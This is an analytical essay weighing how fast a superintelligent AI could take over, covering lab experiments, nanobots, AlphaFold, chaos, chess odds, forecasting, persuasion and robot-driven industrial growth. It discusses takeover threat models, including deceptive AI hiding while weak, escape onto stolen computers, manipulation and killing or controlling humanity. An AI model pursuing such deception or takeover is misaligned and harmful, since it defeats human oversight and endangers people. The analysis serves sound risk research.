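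The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of how far the light would bend. He completed the theory only in 1915, and the new prediction was twice as large. He had found the mistake by thinking, before anyone had measured the effect. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but it also shows the risk of going without tests, because even Einstein's 1911 prediction was wrong.

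Luuk's argument about Archimedes supports the opposite conclusion, but the two examples are compatible. Algebraic notation and calculus come from thought, so a fast enough mind in ancient Syracuse might have invented them. Thought alone could not have supplied the experiments on light or the detailed observations of the planets that Archimedes also lacked. Einstein could check his theory against Mercury's orbit because astronomers had been recording the planet's position for generations.

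A superintelligence could therefore skip an experiment if existing data contain the answer. It would start with far more data than Einstein had, and would probably find a great deal in them that people have missed. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. This shows how long a test can take when it needs an enormous machine, but physicists used and built on the theory behind the prediction throughout those 48 years.

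The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, is better evidence that tests can become faster. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. So we can't assume that the time per test stays fixed. But researchers spent part of the earlier years developing the methods that made the last two so productive. A superintelligence might get through that stage much faster, though it would still have to build and try out the new equipment.

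### Molecular machines at the first attempt

The sharpest dispute over experiments concerns self-replicating molecular machines. The blog post *Contra EY* quotes a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI designs proteins on a computer and has commercial laboratories make them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a powerful enough AI could do, so his argument does not depend on the exact plan.

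*Contra EY* objects that the plan assumes the AI can get everything right without trial and error. The post compares engineering projects that built on decades of earlier work with projects that had little to build on:

| Project | Time it took |
|---|---|
| P-80 jet fighter, from design to finished aircraft | 143 days |
| Moderna's COVID vaccine, from the virus's genetic sequence to the first batch | 45 days |
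| Aeroplanes, from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 years |
| mRNA vaccines, from the first synthesis to mass production | 36 years |
| Submarines, from a working prototype to the first that sank a warship | 63 years |

Molecular machines belong with the last three, and the post concludes that they would take more than 30 years however clever the AI was. That doesn't follow, because inventors spent much of those decades thinking, looking for money or waiting for someone to want the product. If tests that nobody could shorten took up a tenth of a 30-year project, an extremely fast thinker would need three years, or less than four months if they took up a hundredth. The vaccine also shows that the last stage can be fast when the groundwork exists.

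*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* makes a stronger case, based on missing data. It argues that nanobots, if they are possible at all, need focused physical research, and that an AI could not do this research today without the best human-run laboratories. Nobody has built anything like nanobots, so nobody has measured how their parts behave. Physicists had a similar problem with matter at very high energies, and had to build particle accelerators because ordinary measurements revealed almost nothing about it.

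A believer in the scenario can answer that people often underestimate how much can be learned from indirect evidence. Scientists worked out what the Sun is made of by studying its light, which would have seemed impossible in the sixteenth century. An AI also would not need to understand every molecule to produce one working design. It could use only parts whose behaviour it could predict, much as a plumber can deliver water reliably without predicting every swirl in the pipe.

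This is a fair answer to anyone who calls the first-attempt scenario impossible, but it gives little reason to think the scenario is likely. Plumbers know which pipes work because people have tried many of them, and the calculations that chemists can practically run for large molecules are approximations whose errors may be bigger than the effects that matter. The plan also depends on many new parts working together, so small doubts about each would add up, as they did in the nine-step example.

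For the question of a fast catastrophe, the cases between machines that work at the first attempt and machines that take decades matter more than either extreme, although the two sides often argue as if only the extremes were possible. An AI might need twenty rounds of experiments, which would take 40 days at two days per round or more than three years at two months per round. It could also build some of the experiments into the machines themselves, so that it did not have to wait for a laboratory after each round.

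### What AlphaFold showed

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can do. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Critics used to tell Yudkowsky that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict the shapes by calculation. He says he has heard this objection less often since 2020, when AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted many of them about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

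He is right that confident claims about what AI cannot calculate have often been wrong. *Contra EY* lists limits of AlphaFold 2, which gave only one shape for each protein and left out metals and other small molecules that proteins bind to. Google DeepMind removed some of these limits in 2024 with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, metals and many small molecules.

AlphaFold, however, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over roughly half a century. Its success is good evidence that AI can replace further experiments once people have collected enough examples of the same kind. No comparable collection exists for artificial machines that copy themselves. Biologists do have a huge amount of data about living cells, which also copy themselves, so an AI that modified existing organisms would face a much smaller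 gap in the data than one that designed a self-copying machine from scratch.

Researchers may also know a protein's shape without knowing what it does in a cell. Designing a new protein for a purpose is another problem, and AI has recently made progress on that as well.

### Laboratory results from 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five targets. Specialised models then filled in the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The success rate originally reported for RFdiffusion, a specialised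 design program, was 19 per cent.

Results were better on an easier task, redesigning the sequences of parts of existing antibodies. About two thirds of GPT-6.2's new versions still bound their targets. On a computer-only benchmark, 43.7 per cent of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. However, OpenAI's earlier post *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* called such tests of protein models "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

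A success rate of 11 per cent is far too low for an AI to rely on a single untested design, but high enough to make a single round of tests very productive. If each design succeeds independently, 20 designs give a 90 per cent chance of at least one that binds, and 40 give 99 per cent. Suppose a machine needs ten new parts, each with the same success rate. An untested design for the whole machine would work about once in four billion attempts. But with 400 tests, not many more than OpenAI ran, the AI could have 40 versions of each part tested side by side, which would give it about a 90 per cent chance of finding a working version of every part in one round.

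This calculation is very generous, because sticking to a target is a simple job and parts that work individually may not work together. Even so, one round of tests makes an enormous difference compared with none. An AI with a few weeks of laboratory access would be in a far better position than one without access, and much closer to success than the phrase "trial and error" suggests.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes shows that AI can make discoveries in existing data. In September 2026 the company said that Claude agents searching DNA data had found a previously unknown enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Constantin reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) that one agent spotted the CRISPR-like repeats in the DNA by eye. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers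 a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that the agents made the discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists.

In early October, two weeks after the announcement, nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. Two weeks is too short to prove much about how long it must take to find out. But Anthropic had set up its own laboratory for this research, which suggests that its scientists do not expect Claude to work out everything from databases.

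Tests on people are the slowest. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase III trial, the large final trial that normally comes before approval. Insilico found the drug with the help of AI and hopes it will slow idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's filing, says that 47 hospitals and clinics in China will recruit 320 patients and follow them for 52 weeks. The main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose over the year. A superintelligence could not make that year pass faster, though it might identify an earlier sign that the drug works.

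Clinical trials are a poor guide to how long a hostile AI would have to wait, because they take years mainly to show that a drug is safe and helps patients. An AI that wanted to cause harm would not need that evidence, but it would still have to find out whether its invention worked. The earlier stages of drug development are a closer comparison. Luuk estimates that making a compound takes days to weeks and testing whether it is toxic takes weeks to months.

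## What cannot be predicted or calculated

Even an AI with fast laboratories and all the data anyone has collected would have gaps in its knowledge. Errors in a forecast can grow too quickly, a calculation can take too long, and people can keep secrets or change their minds.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. If the first measurement is off by e, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, the forecast is useful for log₂(E/e) days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days, because 2^10 is about a thousand, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty.

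*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos limits some abilities, however intelligent the forecaster. After about ten days, for example, detailed weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages. Better instruments would help a little, but quantum physics restricts how precise any measurement can be.

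In Heninger's (2023) example of pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the table. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown about 244 million times, so an error that began the size of an atom is as large as a disk.

The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns in these systems that people have missed, but that it could not recover most of the lost detail.

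The human brain is the system that matters most for a takeover. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny uncertainties into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in this way, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. This unpredictability would also count against the kind of scenario described in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), where an AI confined to a box makes a remark, its listener uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and a chain of events too subtle for any human to follow ends in disaster.

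Chaos is a good reason to dismiss that story, but it protects people much less against ordinary manipulation. A fraudster who writes to 10,000 people doesn't need to predict what any one of them will do, as long as a few pay.

### Calculations that take too long

A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16, and with 30 about 4 × 10^30. For many such problems, every known method that guarantees the best answer can need exponentially more work as the problem grows. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. As in weather forecasting, a large increase in computing power brings only a small gain.

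Ramez Naam and others have argued from this that AI could not pull far ahead of people. The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst cases, which practical problems rarely require. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Naam's own example was protein folding, where AlphaFold has since made good predictions without an exact calculation.

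One can also often replace a hard problem with an easier one. If a warehouse robot sees poorly, someone can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Gwern's most relevant example is the US National Security Agency, whose methods Edward Snowden leaked. The agency got round encryption without a breakthrough in mathematics, by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and stealing keys.

People face the same limits, so an AI in conflict with them would only need better rules of thumb than theirs. Computational difficulty does protect systems that engineers have built around a hard problem, such as encryption, as long as nobody finds another way in. Decryption requires every digit of the key to be correct, whereas a delivery route can be 1 per cent too long and still be useful.

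### Secrets and other people's choices

Thinking cannot reveal a fact that has left no trace in the available data. For example, if someone chooses a code by rolling a die ten times, there are about 60 million possible codes, and understanding that person's character does not help narrow down which one they have.

Most secrets have weaker protection. People choose memorable passwords, confide in colleagues and keep their plans on networked computers. An AI that could read all of a company's email might know more about its managers' intentions than any one of them does. How much the AI could learn this way would depend on how well people controlled its access.

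People's future choices are harder to discover in advance because they may not have made them yet. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random can expect to win as often as they lose against any opponent, however clever. Being clever also doesn't help anyone predict when an inspector will visit a data centre if the days are chosen at random. But people who try to be unpredictable without dice or a computer tend to fall into patterns.

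titotal lists secret information among the features of the real world that favour the more intelligent side. That is probably true of an AI that has already escaped and can hide its plans. Before that, its developers may have the advantage. They can read its messages, run many copies of it, and put those copies in tests that look like real opportunities to misbehave.

### Chess with missing pieces

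Both players in chess can see the whole board, so the game is a good test of how much skill helps the side with fewer resources. titotal's wins against Stockfish playing without its queen, reported earlier, came from a longer experiment. titotal is a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100, against about 3550 for Stockfish 14, and planned to swap pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale of piece values, Stockfish without its queen starts with 30 points against titotal's 39. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 18 and 27, and titotal's lead grows from 30 to 50 per cent.

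The plan worked less well with smaller handicaps. titotal won about half the games when Stockfish started without its two bishops. When it started without a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

Stockfish, however, looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, which is a poor way to play from a position that such an opponent would win. Developers working with another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have trained versions to play humans when the engine starts with pieces missing. These versions avoid equal trades and keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the engines on his home computers, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

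| Engine | Handicap | Opponent | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Queen | titotal | Won 1 game of 10 |
| Stockfish | Rook | titotal | Lost about 2 per cent of games |
| Leela | Queen | Nakamura, bullet (very fast games) | Drew the match |
| Leela | Rook | Nakamura, blitz (a few minutes each) | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Leela | Knight | Nakamura, blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Leela | Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, blitz | Lost 14–20 |
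| Leela | Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463, slow games | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

Xiong's result comes from a public challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest speed allowed, and Xiong was the only one to finish ahead of the engine. The runner-up scored 25–32.

The slow games in the last row took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money to make the players try. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine played at blitz speed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with an opponent rated about 2400 if it gives up a rook, and about 2600 if it gives up a knight.

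These results make titotal's experiment considerably less reassuring. How large a handicap the stronger side can overcome depends on whether it has learned to exploit its particular opponent. A decade ago, few chess players would have believed that a grandmaster with an extra rook could lose a match.

Thinking time also makes a great difference. At rook odds, Leela's blitz results against the world's top players correspond to a rating of 2909, and its results in the slow games to 2321. A player with a lead of nearly 600 points would be expected to score about 97 per cent. If anything similar holds outside chess, people with time to think would be much harder to beat than people in a hurry, so a fast attack would help an AI by denying people that time, as well as through the damage it did on the first day.

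We cannot use chess to work out how large a handicap an AI would have in the real world, because nobody knows whether humanity's armies, power stations and numbers are worth a pawn or ten queens. titotal points out that defections, betrayals and new technology would all favour the cleverer side, but also that an AI caught early would depend on people for its electricity while the world's armed forces were trying to destroy it. A reader objects that a deceptive AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. People might then not know that a conflict had begun, unlike the players in a chess game.

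The Leela odds programs also had a lot of practice, playing more than a million games by December 2025 while their developers kept adjusting them. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers, but it could not rehearse the whole takeover against humanity a million times first.

### Forecasting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think few real-world tasks leave as much room to exceed human ability as chess does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if they work in teams with simple software. They believe much of the error in such forecasts cannot be eliminated because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the best accuracy possible.

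The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning on the available information, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.21 on average, which is the best possible. One who says 60 per cent will do only slightly worse, at 0.22. A forecaster with more information could do better. For example, an AI that had read the candidates' private polls might correctly say 95 per cent.

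The best test so far sets a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, against a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
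| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were really better (p = 0.935). In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, even ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters last made predictions for this comparison in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those.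 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. The objection does not apply to Wilson's results, because Metaculus's professionals answer the same questions as the AIs.

In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, describes abandoning the view, published a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

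Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but narrowly. AI has matched a team of trained forecasters but has not clearly beaten one. If people are close to the limit, the AI team's scores should now settle near zero. The scores would look much the same at this point if AI were about to overtake them, and the change between spring and summer 2026 is too small to tell which is happening.

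Most questions in these contests are also about events the forecaster does not influence. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI equal to or better than the top humans on such questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. An AI planning a takeover would need conditional forecasts above all, because it would have to judge how people would react to each of its possible actions.

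### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They stress that the act must be against people's own interests because participants in many tests of persuasion have little or nothing to lose. In one evaluation they discuss, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any AI.

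AI is already good at persuading people when they lose nothing by changing their minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those details it had no clear advantage.

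A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

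*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the condition about self-interest. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. People followed the AI's suggestions about 8 percentage points more often than the humans', and they earned less when the AI steered them towards wrong answers.

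This is evidence against the prediction but does not refute it. The sums were small, and the human persuaders were not professionals. The AI had also misled the quiz takers about which answer would pay, so they did not knowingly act against their own interests. Such deception might be enough for an attacker, since someone who believes that an urgent transfer will save the company does not need to be persuaded to harm it. Nobody has shown that an AI can do better than a skilled human fraudster when the stakes are high and the target is suspicious, and the models in these experiments were far weaker than those of late 2026.

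### Plans that adapt

People who expect a superintelligence to take over do not usually claim that it could predict everything. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit such an AI, but denies that this would prevent a takeover. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a capable planner would choose plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Pinball players similarly try to keep the ball away from the parts of the table where they cannot predict its path.

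An AI that can't avoid an unpredictable system could correct its course as it goes. Suppose again that errors double every day. An error left alone for 30 days grows about a billionfold. If the AI measures the system daily and halves the error each time, the error never exceeds twice its original size. A sailor likewise reaches port without a forecast of every gust. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones.

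This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that chaos alone makes people safe, but it assumes that the AI can see what is going wrong and has the means to correct it before the error grows too large. The sailor can steer, whereas an AI hiding on a few stolen computers might see that its plan was failing and be able to do little about it. Every correction would also give people another chance to notice. A plan that needed only one quick action would avoid much of this exposure but would leave the least room to recover from a wrong guess.

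## Dependence on factories, energy and human labour

An AI can adapt its plans only while it is running, and it runs on machines that people build, power and repair. If a takeover interrupted this work for long, the AI would stop running.

### What keeps an AI running

| What the AI needs | Work that people do today |
|---|---|
| Chips | Designing chips, building the machines that print them, running the factories |
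| Electricity | Delivering fuel, operating power stations, repairing lines |
| Cooling | Maintaining pumps, fans and water supplies |
| Working servers | Finding and replacing parts that fail |
| Network connections | Repairing cables and switching equipment |
| Supplies for all of these | Mining, refining, manufacturing and transport |

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023) that superior intelligence does not bring control of factories, energy or human labour. His main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a powerful new bomb. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Einstein to sign it. Building the bomb took the Manhattan Project, which employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and President Truman, not the physicists,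 decided how to use the bombs.

A superintelligence could do far more of the work than Szilard could, including all the physics and engineering design. But most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran enormous plants, and an AI that could not do physical work would still need someone to do that.

Lee also imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years. The expert would probably starve or be killed before making a gun, because that requires tools, which must be made with other tools. Lee thinks intelligence gave humanity power mainly by letting people form large societies of specialists.

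Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, makes a similar argument about the pace of progress. He has a commercial interest in the subject because he now runs Arda, which makes factory automation software. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a November podcast interview, describes his argument that progress is held back by a shortage of chips for experiments, not a shortage of researchers. He therefore rejects the reasoning that automating half of AI researchers' work would double the speed of progress, automating 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99 per cent would make it a hundred times as fast.

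McGrew estimates that AI companies make about 35 per cent of the discoveries their chips would allow. Full automation might raise this to 90 per cent, a one-off gain of about 2.6 times, after which further progress would again require more hardware. Even an AI that could design a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would need existing machinery to build its first factories.

The percentages are rough guesses, and McGrew does not think the limit is permanent. In the same interview, he looks ahead to factories that design and build more factories without human workers.

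### Why killing the workers would be a mistake

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a scenario in which an AI wipes out humanity with a virus. Lee points out that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI that relied on it. Few if any robots can mend overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failed servers, and robots need people to repair them.

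An AI that wants to survive therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive until something can replace them. This reason would not restrain an AI whose goal did not require it to survive, or one that underestimated how much it relied on people.

The argument that an AI would depend on factories and human labour also weakens if the AI can prepare. If it needed 100 servers, had 1,000, and lost a tenth of those remaining each year, it would have enough for about 22 years without new chips. These numbers are made up, but they show that chips might not be the first thing to run out. Power and cooling would have to work throughout, so the AI would still need a few robots able to maintain them, but this is much easier than replacing the world's whole workforce.

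Dependence on workers offers much less protection against an AI that seizes control and leaves people alive. Dictators rely on millions of workers and can still stay in power for decades. Workers could in principle cut off an AI's electricity, but they would have to know that it had taken control, agree to act together and accept the damage to everyone else who used the same supply. An AI that controlled wages or food deliveries could also punish workers who refused to cooperate.

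Lee proposes keeping people in control of the physical world by protecting power stations and factories from hackers and being cautious about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones. Lee expects any AI takeover to happen gradually over decades, leaving plenty of time to change course. That forecast depends on how quickly robots could replace human workers.

### Factories that build factories

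An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Today a company gains little from building factories it cannot staff. If robots could do all the work, more robots would mean more factories, which would make still more robots.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it is trained, whereas making millions of copies of a perfect robot would take years. Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of the industrial explosion.

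The first stage needs hardly any new robots because AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones that film their work and relay advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double each worker's output and that better management could triple the output of firms. The number of manual workers might also double if office workers who lost their jobs to AI took manual jobs. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10.

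In the second stage, robots take over physical work, including making more robots. In the third, nanotechnology would speed up growth because small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first robot doublings in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturers add about half the value of their buildings and machines in a year, so they could in theory replicate them in two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.
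- **From wages.** A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as a typical labourer on $40,000 a year, would do $240,000 worth of work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would be expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back down to about one.

The paper's main text estimates that the first doublings would take about a year, but its appendix concludes that they would take "a few years". Both estimates are faster than the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world, which took six years.

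MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar range with a simpler example. If automated factories can replicate themselves in two years, and three quarters of them do so, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years or even every few months.

The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction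 delays. If people consumed half the output, each doubling would take 20 months. Improved methods might cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, one of Binder's more technical posts.

### From a million robots to a billion

Going from one million robots to one billion takes ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. That would take ten years if the number of robots doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

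The doublings might also get faster as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The table shows the total time the ten doublings would take.

| First doubling | Speed stays the same | Speed doubles after every five doublings | After every three | After every one |
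|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 15 years | 10.8 years | 4 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 2 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 6 months |

Nearly all of these times are measured in years, so an industrial explosion would be far too slow to cause a catastrophe within weeks of a superintelligence's arrival. The times are also much shorter than the decades Lee had in mind.

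Davidson and Hadshar think robot numbers might eventually double every few days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Animals show that such rates are physically possible, but they reproduce without chip factories, which robots would need. Extrapolating past cost reductions is even less reliable at this stage, and the most aggressive version of their calculation has robot numbers doubling in less than a second.

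### The slow start

The estimates all assume that AI can control robots well enough to do nearly any physical job. Binder argues that an AI able to do every job people do remotely could also operate machinery, because human operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and now perform surgery with them. These examples show that the machines can do skilled work under competent control, but not that AI can provide that control. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to doing everything people can.

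A few jobs that only people could do would not necessarily prevent an explosion. Binder argues that if people were still needed for one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes the workers could learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if it is something like maintaining the machines that print advanced chips.

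Today's economy is also poorly suited to rapid growth, because it makes mostly consumer goods and services and few of the machine tools that such growth would need. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition with people's living standards held constant, and finds that output of machinery and metals could double within months. Energy output could not double within two years of full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything it could, and would more likely take four. It would double again about two years later. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year.

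In a simpler version of the model, the size of the initial investment has surprisingly little effect on how long total output takes to double. Doubling would take about five years if investors put 13 per cent of the economy's output into automated industry each year, and about twelve if they put in only 0.1 per cent. An AI that controlled only a small industrial company might therefore be delayed by years rather than generations. But it would have to protect the company throughout that time, and it is hard to hide an industry that keeps doubling in size.

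Energy is the tightest limit in Binder's calculations. In an all-electric economy running on present-day solar panels, power plants would take about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace themselves, counting all their supplies. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a stripped-down solar system, designed to last only a year, that could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder warns that robots and chips might be harder to produce that quickly.

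### Better chips and more chips

More factories could also speed up AI itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops, each with its own delay:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and data | About 3 months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to update factories and print a new stock |
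| Chip production | Builds more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory |

A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks. But the new design makes little difference until many chips have been printed, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. A developer that needed only enough for one large training run could get them sooner.

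Chip production is the slowest feedback loop, but one set of estimates rates it the most likely to accelerate once AI has taken it over. The estimated chance of acceleration is about 50 per cent for software alone, 65 per cent for chip technology alone and 80 per cent for chip production alone. Better algorithms get harder to find, whereas twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories as long as materials last. So if software progress stalled, an intelligence explosion could still follow years later, when robots could build chip factories. These percentages are judgements and leave out delays from regulation or conflict.

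Binder and some readers disagree about whether chips would also hold back the industrial explosion. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader suggests that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the hardest part, because the industry is very complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replies that chips would be only a small part of the economy's physical capital, since one server with eight processors could replace more than a hundred workers.

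That figure depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range for the estimate Binder uses spans a factor of 10,000. If the requirement were a hundred times the central estimate, each server would replace about one worker, and the reader would probably be right.

### Supplies in 2026

Even existing supply chains are proving hard to expand quickly. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), growth is limited by grid connection delays and by shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

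AI companies have coped with the memory shortage partly by outbidding other buyers. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). A superintelligence with money could do the same, but that would only redistribute existing supplies. Once AI had most of the memory, further growth would have to wait for new factories.

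Robot production is growing much faster, from a very low base. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. That is 5.3 times as many as a year earlier, equivalent to a doubling every five months.

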